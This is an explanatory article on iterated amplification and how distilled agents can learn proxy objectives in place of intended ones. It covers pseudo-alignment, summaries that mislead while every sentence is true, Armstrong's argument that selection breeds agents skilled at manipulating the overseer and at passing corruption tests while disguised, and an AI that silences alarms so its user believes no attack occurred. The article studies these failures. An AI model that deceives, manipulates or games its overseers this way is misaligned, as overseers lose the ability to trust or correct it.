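# How distilled agents learn proxy objectives in iterated amplification

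## How iterated amplification works and where a proxy can enter

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system on tasks that are too hard for a person to do or judge. Paul Christiano proposed it while working at OpenAI, and many writers call it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. Training runs in rounds. In the amplification step of each round, a person works with several copies of the current AI, so that the team does better than the person or a single copy could. In the distillation step, a new and faster AI learns to reproduce what the team does or approves. Copies of the new AI then join the person for the next round.

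In distillation, the new AI can learn a proxy objective instead of the one its designers intended. The designers want its output to have a property that they define by its effect, such as leaving the reader better informed. The AI may instead learn to produce output with a feature that merely correlated with that property during training, such as looking informative.

### Why a person's judgement runs out

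Every training method needs a signal of how well the system is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or steer a robot by remote control for the system to copy. But a single person can't set economic policy or secure a large computer network, or take in enough of either task to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting for results is possible but slow. An AI trained on the long-term health of transit systems would get each data point after a ten-year delay.

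Designers facing such a task often pick a quick measure that correlates with what they want and optimise that. Christiano and his co-authors gave the example of user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. It is a decent stand-in until an agent starts maximising it. The agent may then keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

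*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) describes the same difficulty as a trade-off between broad and narrow training methods. Broad methods reward an agent for the eventual consequences of its actions. The agent can then discover strategies that no human would have found, but in practice the reward is always some proxy. Narrow methods train the agent to imitate an expert or to make choices that a person rates as reasonable. They keep the agent close to known human behaviour, which lowers the risk but also limits what the agent can do. Christiano proposed keeping the narrow methods and making the teacher stronger.

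### One full round

Call the person H and the AI that came out of round n A[n]. Suppose the question is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, an example that Christiano and colleagues worked out at some length. The next round then goes like this:

1. H receives the question and, instead of answering it, picks a smaller question that would help, such as how useful each design would be to riders.
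2. A copy of A[n] answers the smaller question. H reads the answer and asks another copy something else: what the designs would cost, or what could go wrong with them.
3. After a fixed number of such exchanges, H combines the answers into a verdict. This takes value judgements as well as facts, because someone has to decide how to compare different benefits and which risks are acceptable.
4. The designers store the original question with the final verdict, repeat the procedure for many other questions, and train A[n+1] on the resulting pairs. A[n+1] learns to give in one go the answer that the team reached in many steps.

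In the following round H can ask larger questions, because the helpers are better. "How useful is each design?" is itself a big question. Answering it means working out which routes and which groups of riders each design serves, how many passengers it can carry and how long they will wait. While the AI is weak, H gets sensible replies only to the small pieces. Once a later version has absorbed the answers that H assembled from those pieces, H can put the larger question to a single copy. As a formula:

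A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

The starting agent A[0] can be an untrained network that answers at random. H ignores it, so Amplify(H, A[0]) amounts to H working alone, and A[1] learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. Each amplification needs to help only a little. Christiano and his co-authors pointed out that if ten copies together do 10% better than one, the agent can still learn from their answers. However, the gain must exceed the ability the agent loses in distillation. In the 2018 implementation, the steps ran in parallel rather than in separate rounds, so the agent trained on a target that kept improving as it did. A second model learned to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, which spared H most of the work.

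If everything goes well, the final agent approximates an enormous team of people. A reader commenting on Cotra's summary calculated the team's size for a simple case, in which each team consists of one human and two copies of the agent, and the initial agent, A[0], provides no help. A[1] then approximates one person, A[2] three, A[3] seven, and A[n] 2ⁿ − 1.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, follows the same pattern. A neural network suggests promising moves, a slow search uses those suggestions to look ahead and choose better moves, and the network then trains to predict what the search chose. The search amplifies the network and the training distils the search. But the rules of Go determine who won regardless of how the network chose its moves, so a bad habit tends to lose games. Iterated amplification has no such external scorer. Christiano and colleagues wrote that its objective is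 only implicit in how H coordinates the copies. A bad habit in a distilled agent therefore shows up only if H or the copies working with H notice it.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as being at a very early stage and reported experiments only on small algorithmic tasks. Much of the argument about the scheme is therefore about what it would do at a scale its inventors had not tried.

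### Imitation and approval

The formula doesn't specify how Distill works, and the choice of method matters a good deal for proxies. The overseer is whoever supplies the training signal, here H together with the copies of A[n]. In imitation-based distillation, the designers train the agent to give the output the overseer would give. In approval-based distillation, the agent proposes an output, the overseer rates it, and training pushes the agent towards highly rated outputs.

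The 2018 experiments used imitation, but the researchers suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the agent to maximise it. Christiano later said he preferred to distil by training the agent to maximise the overseer's approval, in comments printed in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an explainer for newcomers. He added that the overseer has to be the team of human and AI, because an unaided person would not understand what the agent is doing at all.

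Training on approval is attractive because people can often recognise a good idea they could not have produced. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, noted that an agent trained this way might therefore come up with arguments no human would have thought of. Hubinger also noted that it might learn faster, since a considered rating can carry more information than an automatic measure of how closely one text matches another.

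Hubinger's worry is based on what each version converges to. With unlimited data, model size and training time, imitation leads to a huge tree of humans who consult other humans, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Every part of that tree is a person, so one can at least ask whether people organised in this way would give trustworthy answers. Approval leads to a tree in which humans alternate with models, each of which maximises somebody's approval. To vouch for that tree, one would have to know what arbitrary approval-maximising models do, and they might well game the ratings. Hubinger thought a guarantee would be hard to get, but he noted that approval can lead back to the all-human tree if H works out an answer before seeing the agent's and the rating measures only how close the two are.

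The arithmetic above illustrates the concern that training on a reward is unsafe, but it doesn't seem enough to conclude that imitation is safe. A perfect imitator would reproduce the all-human tree, but a real agent has learned some way of predicting answers from finitely many questions. That way may not carry over to the next question, whether the agent was trained by imitation or on approval.

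### A wrong signal, or a wrong rule learned from a right one

The transit example can go wrong in two different ways. In one, the overseer gives high marks to reports that contain many cost figures, whether or not the figures are correct. The agent learns to fill its reports with figures, as the training taught it to, so the fault lies in the overseer's marks.

Now suppose the overseer marks every comparison correctly, but the cheaper design happens to be the better one in every training question. An agent that learns to always pick the cheaper design gets full marks, but its rule will fail on the first city where the cheaper design is a bad one.

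Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied the standard vocabulary for this. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects one model over another, for instance a loss or a reward. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the designers intend, and the overseer who is impressed by figures is a failure of that sort. Inner alignment is the problem of making the objective that the trained model itself pursues, its mesa-objective, match the base objective. They summarised the relation between the two in a formula:

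θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters and π_θ its behaviour. Training selects the parameters whose behaviour scores best on the base objective, O_base. The model selects its behaviour using its own objective, O_mesa. Training never scores O_mesa directly, so it can produce any O_mesa that leads to high-scoring behaviour on the training data.

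Strictly speaking, these definitions apply only to a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans and ranks them by an objective represented inside it. A distilled agent may not do this. The agent that always picks the cheaper design, for example, could be acting on learned habits without any search. Such an agent can still be said to have a behavioural objective, the one an observer would infer from what it does. "Proxy objective" covers both kinds of agent, but when circumstances change, habits would misfire, whereas an optimiser would keep pursuing its proxy competently, possibly by means that nobody saw in training.

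Hubinger and his co-authors called a model pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and all the doors in training are red. In a maze with blue doors and some other red objects, the agent may go to the door or to whatever is red, and we can't tell which from its performance in training.

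They sorted pseudo-alignment into kinds, with cleaning robots as examples, and all of them bear on distillation to some degree:

- In proxy alignment the model pursues something causally tied to the base objective in training. One robot maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans floors until it finds a potted plant full of soil. The answer that looks informative belongs here.
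- In approximate alignment the model cannot represent the base objective exactly and settles for something near it. This is a natural worry for distillation, where a single fast agent has to stand in for a slow team.
- In suboptimality alignment the model behaves well only because of some limitation. A robot that wants as little matter as possible to exist will clean a room if it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. Once it learns better, it stops. A scheme that makes its agents more capable every round ought to worry about good behaviour that rests on a mistake.

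Training can produce a proxy objective partly because the data often do not rule it out. Many objectives may fit the training data, though the designers meant only one. Even data that could in principle distinguish two objectives may fail to do so in practice. In another of the 2019 paper's examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward depends on the lamp rather than the button press. But an agent that cares only about pressing the button behaves exactly like one that cares about the light, so training does not favor one over the other.

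Proxies also save computation. A model that pursues the base objective directly has to work out each time which actions serve it, while a model with a good proxy built in can skip that work. Hubinger and his co-authors inferred that penalising slow models could favour pseudo-aligned ones. They were not writing about distillation, but the point applies well to it, because distillation is meant to reproduce a process's answers with much less computation. The argument is informal, and they said that no complete theory of pseudo-alignment existed.

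Iterated amplification adds its own way for a proxy to enter, because the agent trains only on questions and final answers. H's team reaches those answers by steps that a person can inspect, but the agent doesn't train on the steps. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the decomposition disappears after training and that the agent may solve the task in a totally different way from the team. They counted this as a strength, since working through the pieces separately can be very inefficient. But careful reasoning by the team does not by itself produce careful reasoning in the agent. The questions also keep changing, because a stronger helper lets H ask things that H could not usefully ask before. The scheme's designers therefore have to choose training questions broad enough to cover every subquestion that will come up.

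The two failures need different fixes. A better-informed overseer would stop rewarding padded reports. But that overseer could keep grading the cheap-design agent accurately without ever changing it, unless someone thought to ask about a city where the cheaper design was worse.

### The argument that every round stays safe

The case for the scheme's safety is a proof by induction in outline, though nobody has made it rigorous. "Aligned" in this argument has a modest meaning: the agent is trying to do what the user wants it to do. An agent that paints the wall the wrong shade of blue by mistake still qualifies. In his comments on the explainer, Christiano said that the scheme is not really intended to avoid catastrophic mistakes, only catastrophic actions that the AI takes on purpose. (The form of alignment he mostly hopes to preserve is corrigibility, which in his use means trying to help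 the user and keep the user in control.)

The argument assumes that H is aligned. Suppose A[n] is aligned too. Then H working with several copies of A[n] should also be aligned, since the team is a person coordinating assistants who are all trying to help. If the team is aligned and distillation preserves that alignment, then A[n+1] is aligned. The same reasoning applies to each later round, so every agent in the chain is aligned, however capable it becomes.

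Cotra listed properties that seem necessary but probably not sufficient, including that both amplification and distillation preserve alignment. She requires the distilled agent to do what the overseer would have done in its place. Training must not give it aims that conflict with the overseer's or lose anything important that H cares about. An agent that has learned a proxy fails this condition even if its training scores are perfect.

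The main reason to expect distillation to pass the test is that the teacher is stronger than the pupil. A[n+1] learns from a team that is more capable than it is and can also check its work. This assumes that many copies of A[n], each weaker than A[n+1], can together understand A[n+1] well enough to supervise it. Hubinger raised two doubts. First, the pupil might become stronger than the teacher by finding a more compact way to do what the teacher does, and he thought the method would need such compression to be practical. Second, even a stronger overseer can miss a flaw if hiding it is easier than finding it.

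The induction also requires both links to hold in every round. If A[1] has learned a proxy, the argument no longer applies to A[2], because the overseer that trains A[2] includes copies of A[1]. A[2] may still avoid the error, since H is also part of the overseer and may notice what the copies are doing wrong. But H may also accept their answers without question and teach the error to A[2].

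## Answers that look informative and answers that inform

H asks the copies for help because H can't read everything that bears on a question. For the same reason, H can't easily tell when a copy's answer gives a wrong impression of what it left out. This dependence is a large part of Stuart Armstrong's case against the scheme in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018). Suppose H and copies of A[N], a late and very capable agent, are working on something immensely important, such as a long-term policy. The copies' work includes summarising the evidence and predicting what each policy would do. Armstrong argued that the copies can push H towards any decision by how they phrase their summaries.

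Armstrong thought H would have no recourse if the copies lied in a coordinated way. But he considered it a much more severe problem that "provide H with accurate informative summaries" is "not a clear and fundamental category". True statements alone are enough to manipulate a person, and while designers can say fairly well what makes a sentence false, they are much less able to specify which true sentences a summary should contain or what it should stress.

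The copies don't have to collude, either. Armstrong pointed out that if they all share a bias and can sway H, that is enough for H to end up endorsing choices the copies made. One should expect a shared bias by default, since the copies are all the same network.

Armstrong criticized H's use of the copies in amplification. He had no real objection to distillation and regarded whether it works as an empirical question, but his argument applies to it as well. If the designers can't define an informative summary, they have to train the next agent on examples that H wrote or approved, and the agent may learn something other than what made those examples good.

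### A true summary that misleads

Suppose engineers put a plan through ten tests and it fails eight. H asks a copy for a summary. The copy writes that the plan passed a load test and a cost test, and gives the figures for both. Every sentence is true, but H now has a higher opinion of the plan.

Suppose H starts at even odds that the plan is sound, and that a sound plan passes each test with probability 0.7 and an unsound plan with probability 0.3, independently of the other tests. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds that the plan is sound by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. If H hears only about two passes, H puts the odds at (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, a confidence of 84%. With the full results, which contain six more failures than passes, H would put the odds at (3/7)⁶, a confidence of less than 1%.

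H's only mistake in interpreting the two passes was about how the copy had chosen what to report. If H knew that there were ten tests and that this copy always reports passes and omits failures, H could work out that the plan had failed the other eight. So truthfulness might be enough for a reader who knew how each copy selects what to report. But nobody tells H this, and because training produces these habits, the next round's agent may have different ones.

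Telling the copies to leave nothing out doesn't help much either, since H wanted a summary to avoid reading everything. Any summary omits most of the material. The designers want the omissions to be harmless, which depends on how they affect the reader.

### Informing as an effect on the reader

One way to define informativeness is by how much better the reader's decisions become:

E[U(a(m), θ)] − E[U(a0, θ)]

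Here m is the message, and θ (theta) stands for the facts the reader doesn't know, such as whether the plan is sound. The reader takes action a(m) after reading the message and would have taken a0 without it. U(a, θ) is how good the outcome of action a is, by the reader's values, when the facts are θ. E is the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probability.

Suppose that in the test case adopting a sound plan is worth 10 to H, adopting an unsound one is worth −20, and rejecting the plan is worth 0. At even odds, adopting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average, so without a summary H rejects the plan. After the selective summary, H adopts it. But given all ten results, the probability that the plan is sound is about 0.6%, so adopting it is worth about −19.8 on average. Without the summary H would have got 0, so the gain from the summary is also about −19.8.

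The average has to use the probabilities of someone who has seen all the results. If it uses the 84% that H believes after reading, adopting the plan seems to be worth +5.3. No message can score below zero by the reader's own later beliefs, as long as the reader picks the action that looks best under those beliefs. Asking H "did this help you decide?" is therefore a poor test, because a persuasive message will pass whether or not it misled H. In a task too big for H, there may be nobody who has seen all the results.

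The definition also gives an odd verdict on an honest summary. If the copy reports two passes and eight failures, H rejects the plan, which H would have done anyway. The gain is zero, though H clearly learned something. An alternative is to measure how much more accurate the reader's beliefs become:

E[S(p(m), θ)] − E[S(p0, θ)]

Here p0 is the probability H assigns to the plan being sound before reading, and p(m) is the probability afterwards. S is a score that rises as the probability gets closer to the truth. A common choice is S = −(p − θ)², where θ is 1 for a sound plan and 0 for an unsound one. Suppose the plan is unsound and H starts at 0.5, which scores −0.25. The honest summary raises the score almost to 0, a gain of about 0.25, while the selective summary lowers it to −0.71, a loss of 0.46.

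An advantage of belief accuracy is that nobody needs to write down U. Armstrong described human preferences as underdefined, contradictory and manipulable, and he suspected that every way of summarising might change what H wants. If so, whether the message helped may depend on whether we judge it by H's values before or after reading, and the decision formula doesn't specify which to use.

However, measuring belief accuracy requires choosing which beliefs to score. A copy could make H very accurate about who carried out each test but leave H wrong about the plan. The choice again depends on what H cares about, though it is probably an easier question to settle. For the small factual questions that H asks copies, belief accuracy seems the more workable definition, because most of those questions aren't tied to a decision of their own.

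### When the most helpful reply ignores the question

The decision formula has no symbol for the question H asked, so an agent that maximises the formula will answer the question only if no other message would help H more.

Joe Collman's *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* works out this problem for debate, a related scheme in which two AIs argue before a human judge. He argued that a judge who cares about consequences is always implicitly deciding which output would be best for the world. In his example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob describes a practical way to lower the risk of human extinction and argues that rewarding this message would be best for the world. The rules require the judge to pick the better answer to the question, but a judge convinced by Bob has a strong reason to break them. Bob could add "4" to his message,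 but if the length of answers is limited, the "4" would take space from something more valuable.

Collman gave a more everyday version in replies to readers. The judge and the debaters are in a burning building, and the question is what time to have lunch. One debater proposes one o'clock and the other warns of the fire. Collman doubted that many people would favour "one o'clock", or that we'd want to give much influence to the values of those who would.

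A reader objected that the judge can use the warning and still mark "one o'clock" as the correct answer. Collman replied that the mark is a training signal that influences what the agents will say next time, so a judge who wants to hear about future fires has a reason to reward the warning. The same reader argued that if rewarding non-answers is harmful, a rational judge will know not to do it. Collman agreed that rewarding a non-answer is sometimes correct, and saw this as the source of the problem. If well-behaved agents sometimes ignore the question, ignoring it is no longer strong evidence that an agent has gone wrong. It also becomes harder to keep agents on safe topics by choosing the questions carefully, and an agent that may reply about anything has more room to find a message that exploits the judge's biases, possibly a radical plan to save the world.

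Collman was more than 99% confident that the issue arises with optimal play and human judges who weigh consequences. He was about 70% confident that he had not overlooked a trivial fix and that the issue was too serious to ignore in practice. He was much less sure what follows for iterated amplification, where the designers may be amplifying an assistant that tries to be corrigible, and arguments about human motives may not apply. He also expected less trouble when a judge sees only one small step at a time, and most of H's subquestions in the transit example are small steps like this.

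The designers could restrict agents to yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, which Collman thought would remove the problem in practice. But sometimes the only safe reply is to point out a misunderstanding in the question. The matching fix in the decision formula would be to count only the actions the question was about. "One o'clock" would then score and the fire warning would not, which makes the rule unsuitable for an adviser, though it would work for a quiz.

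### Learning the marks in place of the effect

Both definitions use θ, which the designers usually don't know while they are training the agent. What they have is the text, and they can compute a score from that alone:

M(m) = w₁ × length + w₂ × detail + w₃ × sources + w₄ × confidence of tone

The weights w determine how much each visible mark counts. The formula includes neither the reader nor the facts. The marks are still decent evidence, because a person who has looked into a question can usually give more details and sources than one who hasn't. But Goodhart's law applies once an agent can produce the marks without looking into the question. Such a score can have an effect even if the designers never write it down, because marks like these probably determine much of H's rating of how informative an answer seems.

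In an invented example with 1,000 training questions, the agent chooses between two candidate answers to each question, and H labels one as better. An agent that follows the effect rule picks the answer that leaves H better informed, while one that follows the marks rule picks the answer with the higher M. The two agents pick the same answer on 980 of the questions.

If H labels every question correctly, the effect rule matches all 1,000 labels and the marks rule matches 980. Only 20 questions separate them, and on each of those 20 the worse answer is the one that looks better. Those are the questions on which H is most likely to choose wrongly. If the marks fool H on k of the 20, the effect rule matches 1,000 − k labels and the marks rule matches 980 + k:

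| Questions on which the marks fool H | Labels the effect rule matches | Labels the marks rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 980 |
| 5 | 995 | 985 |
| 10 | 990 | 990 |
| 15 | 985 | 995 |
| 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Once H gets more than half of the 20 wrong, training favours the marks rule. H's careless slips on the other 980 questions don't change this, because they count against both rules equally. Even when H makes no mistakes, the effect rule's advantage is only two percentage points. The marks rule may need much less computation, because it doesn't require a model of the reader, and Hubinger and his co-authors expected that kind of difference to favour proxies.

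If the two rules agree on only 70% of the next round's harder questions, an agent that learned the marks rule picks the worse answer on 300 of every 1,000, although its training score suggested at most 20 errors per 1,000. Agreement might fall because H could spot an invented figure in an answer about bus fares but can't in one about the whole transit network. An agent can then add figures without having found anything out.

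The 70% is made up, but there is a general reason to worry about the real figure. Armstrong wrote T[n] for the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] for the policies it can choose among. He was willing to believe that some procedure could keep A[n+1] aligned on T[n] using P[n]. The scheme, however, needs A[n+1] to be aligned on the new tasks T[n+1] with the wider set of policies P[n+1], and he considered that a completely different and much harder question.

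The designers can improve their chances by looking for questions on which a short, plain answer beats a long and detailed one. A few hundred of these would separate the rules far better than 20 do. This works only where somebody can tell which answer is better, so it works best on the questions for which the scheme is least needed. (Whether a marks rule that gets through one round grows or shrinks in later ones depends on what H and the copies notice.)

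Imitation has a version of the same problem. An agent that learns to write summaries like those of H's team may copy their length and tone but not the selection of evidence that made them useful. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* discusses a closely related case, in which a model trained on question-and-answer pairs that people produced may learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. Both approaches give the same answer wherever the people were right, so those pairs can't be used to distinguish the two.

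### Could H just ask more questions?

In the example of the ten tests, H could ask how many the plan had failed. A copy that never asserts a falsehood would have to say eight or decline to answer, and either reply would alert H. H could also routinely ask every copy for the evidence against its answer. This seems a good defence against crude omissions, and it takes little effort.

Asking a follow-up question works less well when the omission is subtle. The copy that answers it had the same training as the copy that wrote the summary. Asked for contrary evidence, it might describe two mild failures at length and leave out the six serious ones, again without saying anything false. H could keep asking, but only for a limited number of exchanges, and would have to judge whether each reply is complete. That is the original problem on a smaller scale. Making the problem smaller is progress, and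 the whole scheme relies on this kind of progress, but H eventually has to accept an answer without checking it.

One commenter on Armstrong's post had been working with Ought, an organisation that studied how to split questions among people. The commenter argued in the scheme's favour that investigators could inspect the small tasks, trace a bad conclusion to the step that produced it and test that step thoroughly, but admitted that this gets messy with distillation. A distilled agent may have no separate step that dropped the eight failures.

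Debate can reveal omissions that H wouldn't think to ask about. OpenAI illustrated this with a debate about where to go on holiday. One agent recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds convincing because Bali is warmer. The first agent then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. A judge comparing climates might never have asked about passports. Each agent has an incentive to find what the other left out, so H doesn't have to guess what is missing. But the agent must know the missing fact, and H must recognise that it matters.

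### What readers learn from model answers

Researchers at first measured informativeness by looking at the answer. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. A model that always says "No comment" would therefore be perfectly truthful, so they scored informativeness separately, by whether the answer provided information that reduced the uncertainty the question raised.

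In the TruthfulQA paper, the best model tested, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human's. So almost two thirds of the model's true answers were uninformative.

This clearly shows that truth and informativeness are different properties, but the study's informativeness score does not directly measure an answer's effect on the reader. In practice, an answer counted as informative if it was potentially relevant to the question, which a judge can see from the text. The same GPT-3 model gave false but informative answers to 42% of the questions, so essentially all of its false answers counted as informative, even though a reader who believed them would end up worse informed.

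Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to search the web and support its answers with quoted passages. Their best model gave true answers to 75% of the TruthfulQA questions and true and informative ones to 54%. These numbers are of historical interest now. (So is an accident in the scoring: shortening the answers left 74 of them empty, and the empty ones counted as truthful.)

Nakano and his co-authors' use of references is more relevant to distillation. A rater can check whether a passage supports a claim much more easily than they can check the claim itself. But the researchers acknowledged that this gave the model an incentive to pick references that raters would find convincing, even where they didn't fairly represent the evidence. The summary with two passing tests, for example, could carry a correct citation for each. The researchers saw early signs of this problem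 in the model's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. They also warned that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could lead users to rely on them too much. They suggested, as a possible remedy, training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, and described such set-ups as simple cases of iterated amplification, in which the model helps to evaluate itself.

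A more direct approach is to test the readers. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, asked people six questions about a scientific result, gave them an article about it, and then asked the same questions again without letting them look back. Every question had an "I do not know" option, which counted as incorrect. The raw gain is the share of correct answers after reading minus the share before. Because someone who starts with a high score has little room to improve, they also used a normalised gain:

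g = (after − before) / (1 − before)

If a reader's score rises from 40% to 85%, the raw gain is 45 points and g is 0.75, meaning the reader learned three quarters of what was left to learn.

In one of their experiments, people read articles by two AI writers on 20 topics. The first writer was a strong baseline system, and its readers' share of correct answers rose from 41% to about 86%. The researchers had trained the second writer on articles that a simulated reader appeared to learn from, and its readers' share rose from about 42% to 88%. The raw gains were nearly equal, at 44.6 and 45.7 points, and chance could easily explain the difference. The second writer had a higher normalised gain, 0.777 against 0.719, though the difference only just reached statistical significance in the direct comparison (p = 0.048).

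In the same study, people compared the two writers' articles and preferred the second writer's 87% of the time, although readers learned almost the same amount from both. They had the original abstract to compare and most often gave accuracy as their reason, so they weren't simply choosing the flashier text. The quiz may also have missed something they noticed, since it had only six questions and readers were already scoring above 85%. But training an agent on those preferences would push it strongly towards whatever distinguishes the second writer, and the quiz results suggest that readers gain little from it.

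Other ways of scoring the text predicted poorly what readers learned. Soós and colleagues compared normalised gain with measures of overlap between article and abstract, and with an AI judge's ratings for qualities such as clarity and completeness. The rank correlations ran from about zero to 0.3, and every confidence interval included zero. With only 20 topics, the study can't rule out that some of these scores are moderately useful, but it gives reason to doubt that judging an article's visible qualities can safely replace testing the reader.

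Soós and colleagues also built the simulated reader because testing people is expensive. A language model answering the questions directly got 91.6% right, compared with 35.2% for human readers, and never answered that it didn't know. It could often work out the answer even when the text hadn't explained it. The researchers made the simulator answer from a short memory of the article and spread its probability over several options, which lowered its score to 39.1%. Even then, it couldn't reliably predict which topics people would learn most about. A copy of A[n] standing in for H to help judge its successor would probably have the same trouble, since it may already have the information that the summary leaves out.

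Selecting for learning seemed to improve what the writer included. In the examples Soós and colleagues picked out, the second writer's articles kept negative findings and spelled out numerical inferences that the baseline omitted or blurred. The eight failed tests are negative findings of this kind. But the questions came from the abstract, so the quiz can only detect omissions of things in the abstract. If the abstract had mentioned only the two passes, the misleading summary would have received full marks. The researchers warned that optimising for such a test could encourage writing that makes the questions easy to answer at the expense of nuance and caution. They also expected that training directly on the score might overfit to the questions or to quirks of the simulated reader.

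Explanations that a model writes for a particular learner don't reliably teach, either. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) studied seven lessons for trainee tutors. All learners received ordinary feedback on their mistakes and could also ask a language model for an explanation. Stronger learners may be more likely to ask, so the researchers adjusted for how likely each learner was to ask. They then found a significant benefit in two of the lessons, with standardised effects of 0.28 and 0.33. These effects are modest, and nobody could have found them by reading the explanations. The other five lessons may have had benefits too small for the study to detect.

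Designers could apply the same idea to H by testing H after each summary and rewarding the agent according to H's score. Where someone knows the answers, this would be much better than asking H how informative the summary seemed. But the test needs an answer key, and nobody has one for the questions on which H most needs A[N]. The designers would have to train on questions with a key and hope that the agent still informs H on the rest.

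## Answers selected because the overseer accepts them

When a question has no answer key, the only test of an answer is whether H accepts it, and H will accept some bad answers. If the designers train the next agent on the accepted answers, that agent learns to produce whatever H tends to accept. This can happen even if no agent wants H's acceptance or knows anything about H.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that a system of aligned parts doesn't always produce aligned output, so the scheme needs some further assumption. He compared this with John Searle's thought experiment about a system that replies in Chinese because a person inside it, who speaks only English, follows written rules. Searle argued that if the person doesn't understand Chinese, the system doesn't either. Yudkowsky thought the system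 might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't, and that we likewise can't assume a system is aligned because its parts are.

### Stopping at the first plan H likes

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong describes a sensible shortcut H might take when H wants a plan. H gives the task to several copies of A[n], each starting from a different seed, which may mean different information, a different part of the problem to focus on, or just different random numbers. As soon as H sees a plan H likes, H stops the other copies. Distillation then produces an A[n+1] that resembles the programs that got an acceptable answer to H fastest.

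Armstrong expected that a few more rounds of this would make A[n+4] extremely good at manipulating H. By then H might not notice the problem, and couldn't fix it anyway because H would be relying on the same copies to investigate it. Armstrong thought the copies were unlikely to share a goal at the start, but he argued that very little pressure is enough to produce the same behaviour.

Some invented numbers illustrate how little. Suppose one copy in ten takes a persuasive approach, making a plan attractive before checking that it works, while the rest are careful. Suppose also that at any moment a persuasive copy is twice as likely as a careful one to be the next to win H's acceptance. If A[n+1] takes each approach as often as the accepted plans did, then:

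odds of a persuasive approach after k rounds = rᵏ × starting odds

Here r is the ratio between the speeds at which the two approaches win acceptance. In this case, r is 2 and the starting odds are 1 to 9.

| Agent | Share taking the persuasive approach |
|---|---|
| A[n] | 10% |
| A[n+1] | 18% |
| A[n+2] | 31% |
| A[n+3] | 47% |
| A[n+4] | 64% |

Even with r at only 1.1, the persuasive approach would reach half of all answers after about 23 rounds, and this calculation does not require any copy to intend anything.

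But the calculation only shows an existing habit spreading. Armstrong's stronger conclusion, that agents become extremely good at manipulation, requires new and better ways of persuading H to keep appearing. Noise in distillation and the agents' growing abilities would produce some, but it is hard to say how many, and his four rounds seem to be an illustration rather than an estimate. On the other hand, the calculation keeps r fixed, and r should rise if H relies more and more on the affected copies to judge plans.

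Armstrong conceded that his example would be easy to patch. H could let every copy finish and then compare the plans, which would remove the advantage of speed, although H would still pick the plan H liked most. Armstrong wrote that he could probably think of more examples and that somebody could very likely patch those too. But he called patching until nobody can find another hole "a disastrous way of doing things". He wanted a principled reason to expect that holes, including ones nobody has thought of, are very unlikely.

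H can also start the manipulation. In another of Armstrong's examples, H works well with A[n] but distrusts the people who will work with its more powerful successors. So H asks the copies for phrases that would sway those people, and tests the results on H's own judgement. H may have good motives, such as keeping later rounds to a definition of low-impact behaviour that H trusts. But distillation then produces an agent skilled at manipulating overseers, and that agent may not retain those motives.

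### Testing for corruption

Armstrong argued that any test that discards copies showing signs of manipulation creates the same kind of pressure. An H who looks for corrupted agents encourages agents that look uncorrupted. Some of these will really be uncorrupted, but a corrupted agent may find it easier than an honest one to appear "more saintly than the saints".

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate agents, of which 900 are honest, 90 are crudely corrupted and 10 are corrupted but well disguised. The test passes 90% of the honest agents, 10% of the crude ones and 99% of the disguised ones, leaving 810 honest, 9 crude and about 10 disguised. The corrupted share falls from 10% to 2.3%, so the test is well worth running. But over half of the remaining corrupted agents are now disguised, and if the designers kept selecting with the same test, the ratio of disguised to honest agents would rise by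 10% each time.

Armstrong applied the argument to C, the criteria designers might use to check that a round has preserved alignment. He doubted that anyone could define C perfectly, since the task isn't well defined, and he expected selection over many rounds to turn A[n] into an agent that maximises C. This should happen more slowly if the designers only use C to reject a few terrible agents, which is much weaker selection than picking the top scorer in every round.

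### A silent alarm and a copied painting

Christiano described a similar problem for agents trained on reward. In his example, a user wants an AI to protect them from attack, and rewards it when no attack appears to have happened. The AI therefore searches for actions that it expects will lead the user to conclude "I wasn't attacked". It could do this by undermining whatever would have alerted the user. Likewise, an AI rewarded for acquiring resources could convince the user that they have resources they don't.

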